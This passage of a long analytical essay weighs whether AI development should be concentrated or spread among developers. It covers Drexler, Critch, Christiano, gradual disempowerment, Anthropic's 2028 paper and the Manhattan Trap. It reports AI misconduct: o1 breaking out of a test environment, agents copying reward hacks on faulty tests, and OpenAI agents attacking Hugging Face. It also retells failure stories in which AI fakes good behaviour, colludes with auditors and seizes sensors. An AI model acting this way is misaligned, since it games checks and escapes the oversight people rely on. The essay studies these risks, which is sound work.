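The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical of many of its conclusions. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Running a company, for instance, involves politics, supply chains and surprises, and it is hard to see how to divide that work into small jobs without losing what a good chief executive adds.

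Shah expected people to stay in charge by treating AI advice the way drivers treat a navigation app, nearly always following it but checking that the road isn't closed. Ngo replied that these people would be like a board of directors, with the AI as chief executive. A board can dismiss the chief executive, but it doesn't run the company and may not notice a problem in time.

### Language models and the products of 2026

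Drexler revisited his forecast in 2023, after large language models had changed the field. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but one general model could provide many of them. This weakened his argument that a general agent would be far more complicated to build than a set of services, though he did not think it decisive. He now thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. He also worried that a language model able to imitate any character could imitate a malicious AI. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an organised group of limited ones, and he expected the main threat to come from people misusing AI.

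As of late 2026, Drexler's forecast is half right. Companies sell AI mainly as a service, and customers ask the same few models to translate, write software and give advice, usually one task at a time. AI does a growing share of AI research, across many tasks and tools, much as he described. No single program has improved itself in isolation until it surpassed the rest of the world.

The systems are much less separate than Drexler expected, however. A company may have one copy of a model write code and another check it, but both copies come from the same training. Instructions and extra training can make them behave differently, though perhaps not enough to make their failures independent. Developers also run these models as agents that work for long periods with little supervision, sometimes in large teams, where agents can pick up bad conduct from one another. The "limited" tasks that AI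 systems can do have also become large, as METR's time horizons show.

A limited task does not guarantee limited methods, either. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The page argues that training on harder problems makes models more driven, and that companies build agents because their users want them. The second claim describes the current market well, but the first is harder to judge from a few incidents. Still, Drexler expected training to discourage behaviour like o1's because work outside the task wastes effort, and here that work was a way to finish the task.

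### The deciding assumption

Drexler's neutrality about whether one developer leads or many do depends on limited services staying competitive with general agents. If they do, developers have little reason to build the agents that could take over, whether there is one developer or 20. If general agents are much better, each developer has a strong reason to build one, and the number of developers and how far apart they are matter again. Gwern and Ngo both dispute Drexler's assumption, arguing that general agents are much better.

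The size of this disadvantage, a form of safety tax, also matters. If separate services with human approval cost 5 percent more than a general agent, many buyers would pay for the extra control, and a law could make the rest do so. If the services took twice as long, a company with rivals close behind could hardly use them without being overtaken, but a company with a long lead could, as could a group of countries that had agreed to use them. Under Drexler's model, a delay that large would strengthen the case for either concentration or an enforceable agreement.

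However, Drexler's safeguards against collusion depend on variety among models, so they could be weaker if a single developer built all the services. That developer would be tempted to save money by using one model for everything. Several developers training their own models would produce some of the variety without anyone planning it.

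## Multipolar failure stories: catastrophe with no single culprit

Having several developers may make it harder for AI systems to collude, but it also makes the developers compete. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch used a set of short stories to argue that competition between automated companies could kill everyone without any person or machine intending it.

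### The production web

Critch's main story begins with useful office software:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing firms turn it into software that advises managers, and the managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that automate their decisions negotiate faster and close more deals. Those that keep people in charge fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.
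3. The most automated companies, in sectors such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, machines replace most of their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
4. Goods become very cheap, so it is hard to show in court that anyone has suffered harm. The companies stop using human-run banks, and regulators lose track of what they are doing.
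5. People eventually realise that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are too well defended, and too necessary to daily life, for anyone to stop them. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can live.

Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones.

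He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when somebody disrupts part of it, and agent-agnostic because the outcome doesn't depend on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading everyone to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

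Competition keeps the production web going, because if a government closes one company, a rival takes over its customers. Critch therefore thinks that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems would not be enough, and that people would also have to change the conditions under which companies compete. He applies the same idea to war, in a scenario where two countries each promise to answer any attack with annihilation and build a system to detect attacks. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies whether it retaliates by itself or officers retaliate because they trust its warning.

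### Why would the owners let it happen?

In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano argued that the machines in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. He reasoned that a company's AI that does what the shareholders want has no reason to value production for its own sake. Shareholders need oxygen to live, so if it were running short, an aligned AI would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity for the company's factories. An aligned chief executive would also explain the danger to the board and ask for help in avoiding it.

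Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control step by step. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to consult them less often. The AI warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to proceed. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they never agree to stop, partly because antitrust law discourages such agreements between competitors.

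The boards face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival companies are each worth 10 to their owners if both keep the meetings, and 8 if neither does. If only one drops them, it is worth 12 and its slower rival is worth 5. Each board gains by dropping the meetings whatever the other does, so both companies end up worth 8. A contract that fined either company 4 for dropping them would remove the incentive.

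Christiano replied that the AI chief executive in Critch's story is still misaligned. He considers an AI that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they really want a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The two disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano would call a system aligned only if it kept serving its owners when they weren't checking. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries that small shortfalls compound over many decisions, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

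They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to look after people. Christiano thought it costs very little. He estimated that an owner who reinvested 95 percent of her income while everyone else reinvested 99 percent would lose about half her share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his argument. Critch accepted that the long-run cost is small, but thought that ruthless companies could gain enough early on for others to copy them.

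Critch added that different countries' production sectors might cooperate with each other better than the countries themselves do. Christiano asked for an example, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose business. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why it would be easier for companies to make such deals than for governments to restrain them.

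Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought governments would step in. A few of them have legal and physical power over nearly all the leading companies, and they already regulate business for reasons much less serious than extinction. He argued that honest AI advisers would tell political leaders that an unregulated race would kill them too. He compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders protect their own lives, rather than to climate change, where action mostly benefits other people. But he warned that the balance could change if AI allowed tiny firms and countries to match the superpowers before anyone could block them.

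Critch wanted more research on bargaining, transparency and cooperation between institutions, along with measures to reduce competitive pressure. Christiano thought work on aligning individual systems was the easiest way to make progress, because companies would have less reason to use misaligned AI if the safety tax were small. Each agreed that the other's approach could help. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay, thought solving either problem would make the story implausible, and Critch agreed.

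### Christiano's own failure stories

Misalignment is essential to Christiano's own earlier account of a catastrophe with no single culprit. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes what he thinks might happen if developers fail to solve alignment.

The first danger is that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can train AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, but reports also fall when people are afraid to complain. For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. As AI-run institutions become more complicated, AI trained on measurable results takes over that work too, and human intentions gradually stop shaping society.

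The second danger is that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, because pleasing its developers is a good way to gain influence, so tests for good behaviour could reward the systems best at faking good behaviour. These systems might behave well for years. Then a war or a cyberattack could cause a few of them to fail, their failures could disrupt others, and at some point the systems would gain more influence by misbehaving than by cooperating.

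In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagined a more competent society that still fails. AI runs factories, investments and armies that nobody fully understands, so people judge the AI by its results. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a fraudulent fund, and a factory colludes with its auditors. People respond sensibly, penalising fraud discovered later and adding cameras, satellites and more auditors to check the existing ones.

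Each repair also trains the systems to avoid anything people would eventually recognise as trouble. In time, machines build and maintain the sensors. Finally, they seize the sensors and data centres, feed them favourable data, and kill or disable anyone who tries to interfere.

Competition makes the danger in this story harder to escape because neither the United States nor China can stop the machinery alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. But the AI systems cause the final disaster, and Christiano told Critch that every machine in the story was misaligned. He doesn't present the story as his main forecast. Compared with what he expects, alignment in the story is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse.

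Neither of Christiano's stories does much to support the idea that a single developer would be safe. In 2019 he expected a fast takeoff to produce the same basic problems inside one laboratory. But in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he agreed with a questioner that people would be more likely to understand AI systems if there were fewer of them and more human work went into each. He thought this would reduce the risk but not remove it.

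### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument closer to Critch's. It claims that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60 percent of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does all this work, institutions can neglect people and still prosper. Some states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes already have less reason to listen to their citizens.

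Each loss of human influence makes the next more likely. Companies that replace their workers can spend the profits on lobbying against limits to automation. A government might support the unemployed with payments, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but lose their say over the future. In the worst, companies run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford to live.

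Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests even if no AI seeks power and every system follows the goals its users gave it, so aligning individual systems is "not sufficient". They quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who gave a 50 percent chance that people would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. In the 2021 exchange, he had given at least a 10 percent chance to a race between cultures ending in extinction this century, and about 3 percent to a takeover by a single power.

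Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), argues that the convincing versions of this story either depend on misalignment or leave a small group of people in charge. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Most people might lose their power, but he finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose theirs. There are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they could ask truthful AI for advice. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

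Davidson also expects people to respond as the problem develops, with help from AI. Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. If governments could interrupt that progress, they would have more time to see where automation was leading.

A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author answered a similar objection by pointing out that institutions, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. Chief executives and prime ministers often serve the organisations they are supposed to direct, so an AI faithful to an organisation might not be faithful to anyone in it. Another reply conceded that the outcome might depend entirely on how difficult it is to coordinate. If it is very difficult, people could foresee the danger and still fail to avoid it.

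Davidson then tried to make the strongest version of the argument. He imagined about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting models for customers. In this scenario, people choose AI that flatters them and come to believe whatever justifies the choices that competition rewards. Countries can't check each other's systems, because an AI sent to inspect a rival's training data might pass on the rival's secrets. Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because he expects power to be more concentrated, which would make coordination easier. If he is right, concentration protects against this kind of failure but makes rule by a small group more likely.

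### Do many AI systems fail independently?

The number of developers also affects the risk of misalignment, and the effect depends on whether their systems fail together. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 percent chance of building a misaligned system. If those chances are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one developer builds one, and a one in ten billion chance that all ten do. If the systems always fail together, both chances are 10 percent. Correlation therefore reduces the danger if one misaligned system is enough to cause catastrophe, and greatly increases it if one aligned system could contain the others.

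AI systems might fail together because they share training methods or because they influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the second possibility in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or break an explicit rule by writing code to fit the test.

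When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw a rejected cheat still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing in the networks marked any work as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent within three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating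 does not always spread.

These results are good evidence that agents running on the same model can fail together even when each would usually behave well alone, but weaker evidence about rival developers. Each network consisted of copies of a single model, so Vaid did not test whether cheating would spread from one company's agents to another's. Five of the six commercial models came from OpenAI. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Two openly available models from other developers copied cheats, so the weakness isn't confined to OpenAI's models.

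The difference between Claude and the others suggests that variety among developers could stop some failures from spreading. But companies may not differ consistently in this way, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Cheating on a programming test is also very different from taking over the world. Rival systems seeking power would have to cooperate deliberately, as they do in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, whereas a system can copy a neighbour's code without any plan to cooperate.

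### Whether owners can coordinate

Critch's argument, and the version of gradual disempowerment that doesn't need misaligned AI, depend on the assumption that the owners of aligned systems can't coordinate against competitive pressure. Formal models of racing describe a similar problem among developers who cut corners on safety. If the owners can make and enforce agreements, the case against diffusion weakens sharply. Companies could keep people in charge without losing customers, and countries could regulate without falling behind. Misalignment would still be a danger, but a single developer would face it too.

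If the owners can't coordinate, each new competitor makes it harder to be careful. This is a reason to have fewer developers, or a government strong enough to impose the same rules on all of them. It isn't an argument that a singleton is necessary, and Critch asks for better ways to cooperate instead.

How widely AI development spreads could determine whether coordination is possible. Five developers in two countries might reach an agreement that 500 developers in 50 countries could not. Shulman's reassurance depends on a few governments controlling nearly all the companies that matter, and Davidson's depends on a small group of leaders who can bargain with each other.

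## National-lead strategies: Situational Awareness and Anthropic's 2028 paper

If rival countries can't agree to be careful, one of them could try to get far enough ahead to be careful alone without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, set out an influential version of this strategy in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that an American-led alliance needs a healthy lead over China, perhaps two years, so that it can use part of that lead to work on safety. Anthropic's *2028* paper recommends something similar but expects less abrupt change.

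### A lead to spend

Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies, which might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He expected superintelligence by 2030.

Aschenbrenner also expected superintelligence to give its owners a decisive military advantage. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people to Iraq's 20,000 to 50,000. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Better sensors and swarms of tiny drones might even find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before it could retaliate. If takeoff were fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice.

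The same lead would allow time for safety work. Aschenbrenner imagines that the leader might need to pause for six months during the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. A leader two years ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead. With a lead of only two months, he thinks, fear of China would almost certainly push the United States to continue without pausing. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if China accepted safety rules and gave up any superintelligence project of its own.

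In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies could develop superintelligence safely. Their security in 2024 was so weak that he expected China to steal their algorithms, and he thought competition would tempt them to rush. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would bring the leading labs into one national project, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site and help from allies such as Britain and Japan. This is mainly a forecast, and he isn't confident that the government would run the project well.

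The plan depends on Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment, which he explains in the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*. Developers currently shape a model's behaviour by having people rate its answers, but this stops working when the model writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow. He expects researchers to muddle through. AI assistants could help people check the work, and other tools could detect lying from a model's internal activity. If these methods worked on systems slightly smarter than people, those systems could do the research needed to align much smarter ones.

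In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner worries most about the speed of takeoff. If it lasts less than a year, alignment methods that work at the start may fail within months, and the first serious failure might be catastrophic. He therefore treats alignment as a problem that extra months could solve. If it needed decades of work, a two-year lead would make little difference.

### Anthropic's lead in computing power

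Anthropic bases its proposed lead of 12 to 24 months on chips. It cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Anthropic asks Washington to stop chip smuggling and the use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, to deter Chinese companies from copying American models, and to promote American AI abroad. If this works, China will not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

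Whether 11 times the computing power gives a 12-month lead depends on the pace of progress. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that bigger computers and better algorithms were each equivalent to a roughly threefold increase in computing power every year, or about tenfold together. At that rate, an 11-fold advantage gives a lead of about a year, the bottom of Anthropic's range. If progress became twice as fast, the same advantage would give a lead of six months. However, Anthropic expects the advantage to grow, because a company with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms.

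The paper's main safety argument is that a close race makes companies rush and governments hesitate. It also cites evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures concern misuse of AI and don't show that a close race makes American companies careless. Anthropic offers a plausible argument for that claim but no measurements.

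### Takeoff and the finish line

Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race that one side wins for good. It considers having the best models the most important of four advantages, ahead of using AI widely at home, selling it abroad and staying politically stable. A country with slightly worse models could still come out ahead if it put them to work faster in its economy and armed forces. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thinks those who have superintelligence will completely dominate those who don't.

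The two strategies differ less than they first appear to. Like Situational Awareness, Anthropic's paper expects AI to speed up AI research, and it thinks the best systems may amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028. It also says an advantage in computing power will compound into a durable lead. If the compounding were strong enough, the race would have a finish line, although the paper says it has none.

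A contest without an end also changes the case for using a lead to slow down. In Aschenbrenner's account, there is an obvious time to slow down, in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and China eventually stops threatening to catch up. In Anthropic's paper that threat never ends, so the leading country would have to win back any month it gave up. But it would also lose less by giving up a month, because falling behind would not mean permanent defeat. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the lead it would want to use this way. In its favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that nobody is giving up much of it.

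### How large the gap is, and what narrows it

In May, Anthropic estimated that the United States led by "at least several months". In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both estimates fit Epoch AI's average of seven months. An 18-month lead, the middle of Anthropic's target range, would be about two and a half times that average.

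Anthropic says the gap is narrow because of smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It notes that American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and that two Chinese companies reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The 4 percent figure for Huawei therefore understates what Chinese developers can use. Anthropic grants that they have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but doesn't think these make up for the shortage of chips.

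Anthropic argues that finding more efficient methods itself takes a lot of computing power, and that Chinese executives complain about the shortage. This is its answer to those who worry that restrictions will push Chinese laboratories to find such methods and so narrow the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, since distillation lets competitors copy its products. Aschenbrenner worried more about espionage and construction. He thought China might make good enough chips in large numbers within a few years and could build power stations much faster than the United States. If Anthropic's figures are right, chips have been a harder problem for China than he thought.

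The dispute affects how much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by copying American models, they would also slow down once they had nothing better to copy, so a six-month pause might shrink the lead by less than six months. If they keep up through their own research, the lead would shrink by about a month for each month of the pause. Theft of a finished model would be worse than either case, because it could wipe out the lead at once.

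### What a six-week delay buys

Anthropic has since provided the clearest test so far of whether a leading company will delay its work for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. He announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision, and he calls the delay very substantial, given that American rivals are seldom more than a few months apart.

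The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The postponement is shorter than the delay itself because the rest of Anthropic's research carries on. If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic probably also loses little of its lead, so the delay is weak evidence that it would be willing to give up more. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for something else anyway.

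The estimate measures lost speed but not any safety gained. Six weeks of security work could be very valuable if it stopped a spy from copying the model. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

Amodei also proposes a stronger measure, a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and he suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland calculates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is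 only slightly worse. Both calculations use the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so neither independently confirms the other.

These delays are much shorter than the time Amodei has asked for. His first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared that plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After the second essay, he raised the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

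Lifland's deeper objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. If he is right, a leader could use up its whole lead and still not have a safe system. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would fall back on something like a national lead only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and the United States would then move as slowly as it could without losing.

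### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They accept two of those assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

Suppose that the United States starts such a project. China would see a threat to its existence and might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project finished. (Sabotage, a milder response, is the basis of the deterrence proposal known as MAIM.) Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

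- China might not realise what superintelligence can do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The project might stay secret. This is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres, huge amounts of electricity and many well-known researchers.
- China might expect to win. But then the race must be close, and the United States has no spare time for safety.

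If Chinese spies can steal the results, China keeps up and the American lead disappears. But security good enough to stop them gives China more reason to attack.

A project that survived all this might still lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but argue that a decisive advantage makes it more likely and more harmful. An AI able to defeat the world's armies would be extremely dangerous if it stopped obeying its owners. A country could gain such an advantage only if its AI improved too quickly for others to catch up or intervene, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Even an obedient AI would give the few people in charge of it enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

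Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate it with these payoffs for each country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 2 | 1 |

(The printed table swaps the 0 and the 2 if read in the usual order, but that reading would contradict the accompanying explanation.) With these numbers, a country does better to hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back too. Verification can therefore be imperfect, as long as it exposes cheating often enough to keep each side reasonably confident that the other will hold back.

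This result depends on setting the payoff for racing alone at 2. A country that raced alone might instead gain 12, because it would dominate the world with an AI that probably obeyed it. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Someone as optimistic about alignment as Aschenbrenner might well choose the higher payoff.

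Another example in the paper shows why a government that took the danger seriously might still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build theirs. Inspections that cut the Chinese risk from 20 percent to 5 would reverse the decision.

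### The reply: breakout

The best reply comes from Aschenbrenner's essay, which appeared six months before *The Manhattan Trap*. He argues that a treaty would be too easy to break. Cold War arms control worked, he says, because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, since the first country to cheat could threaten all the others. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, an agreement not to build superintelligence has the same weakness. A government might prefer that nobody raced and still start a secret programme for fear that its rival already had.

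Katzke and Futerman expect satellites to spot the data centres that a secret project would need, and think inspectors could tell such a project apart from most civilian AI. But detection helps only if it leaves time to respond. Rivals who noticed a forbidden six-month project after two months would have four months to act, but if the project took only six weeks, they might have no time at all. A country might also not need a new data centre, since companies already own huge ones for commercial use. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power.

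In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Katzke and Futerman's confidence in verification therefore looks premature, although their account of the dangers doesn't depend on it.

Aschenbrenner's reply leaves one of those dangers largely unanswered. He wants to offer China a deal once the United States is sure to win, but China would have the strongest reason to attack just before then. He acknowledges that incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". He argues that a lead is less dangerous than a treaty that might collapse, not that a lead is safe.

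The argument counts less against Anthropic's paper. If superintelligence brings a large advantage but no final victory, China has less reason to start a war over it. A country would also gain less by cheating on a treaty, so the case against negotiating is weaker. The paper supports safety talks with China, though it says they would go best if the United States were far ahead.

### Whether the leader would slow down

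Both plans need a leader that will slow down when warning signs appear. If the leader would continue anyway, there would still be a political reason to stay ahead of an authoritarian government, but no longer a safety reason. Someone concerned only with misalignment would then do better to seek a binding agreement or closely matched rivals.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. There is now some evidence of such willingness. OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, and Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training for two weeks. Anthropic's longer delay was a precaution, not a response to a warning sign of this kind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable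 pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Both delays were much shorter than the six months Aschenbrenner imagines.

Signs of misalignment may also be hard to read. Aschenbrenner describes a week in which alignment tests look ambiguous, someone proposes delaying the next training run by three months, and intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current model. A leader that believes it is more careful than its rivals has another reason to continue. RogerDearnaley gives an example in which AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company builds it and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. The careful company would be wrong to stop alone in that case, but every company can believe that it is the careful one.

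Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. How much this promise means depends on what evidence would change his mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, discussing an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

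Even a company willing to slow down may have little time to do so. The 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's paper are a lead over China, but a company that stopped for six months would lose its place to other American companies long before a Chinese company caught up. Aschenbrenner's national project avoids this problem by merging the competitors. Anthropic's paper keeps them separate, so they would have to slow down together. Amodei's first essay proposes this, and notes that some forms of cooperation are legally difficult without government support.

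He now also wants the government to be able to block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would no longer have to choose between caution and their place in the market. But officials would make the decision, and according to Anthropic, they may be reluctant to act when China is close behind.

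## Forethought on a single Western project: how far the leader can be trusted

Aschenbrenner expects the government to merge the American companies into one national project. This would stop them racing each other, but it would also put one organisation in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these effects in Forethought's note on whether there should be just one Western AGI project. They count the West as centralised if only one project does pretraining, whether the government has merged the companies or shut down all but the leader. Licensing every large training run would not count as centralisation if several companies still did the training.

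### What a merger would change

A single project would end races between American companies, although its own teams might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson doubt this gains much, because they compare it with several companies under decent regulation rather than with unregulated competition. Competition can also make companies more careful. A company can win business by selling a safer system or exposing faults in a rival's, and it may publish safety research to look responsible. Hadshar and Davidson leave open whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to hurry, and how well a government could regulate the companies.

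A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling the companies' chips would speed up American work, but a huge project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan. One commenter on the note saw the bureaucracy as a benefit, because slower progress would leave more time to solve alignment. Forethought called this view reasonable but said it would rather have competent people choose what to slow down.

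Information security here mostly means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, since anyone who copies them can run the model. Having several projects gives thieves more targets. A commenter supposed that a hacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from one national project, and a 33 percent chance against each of three companies because the hacker has to divide the effort. If the three attempts are independent, the hacker has a 70 percent chance (1 − 0.67³) of succeeding at least once. Forethought answered that security only has to be good enough, and that the government could probably bring two to five projects up to a high standard.

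A national project might also attract more attacks. Spies could try to recruit any of 300 people at three companies with 100 staff each, but a single project that the US government had expanded to beat China might employ 1,000. Chinese leaders would also infer from its creation that the United States considered AGI decisive, which could provoke serious attacks before the defences were ready.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident about concentration of power. A single project would have no Western rival with comparable models, and less reason to sell its own best models. A commenter pointed out that a monopolist would still want to sell, at high prices. Forethought replied that the project could sell its weaker models at a large mark-up and keep the strongest for itself. The project would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies could be, since several companies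 would have to share the president's attention.

Rules could limit all this, for example by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. But the project would have no competitors to take its customers if it stopped selling good models. Only a rule would require it to keep selling them, and it may be powerful enough to change that rule.

### A tentative verdict

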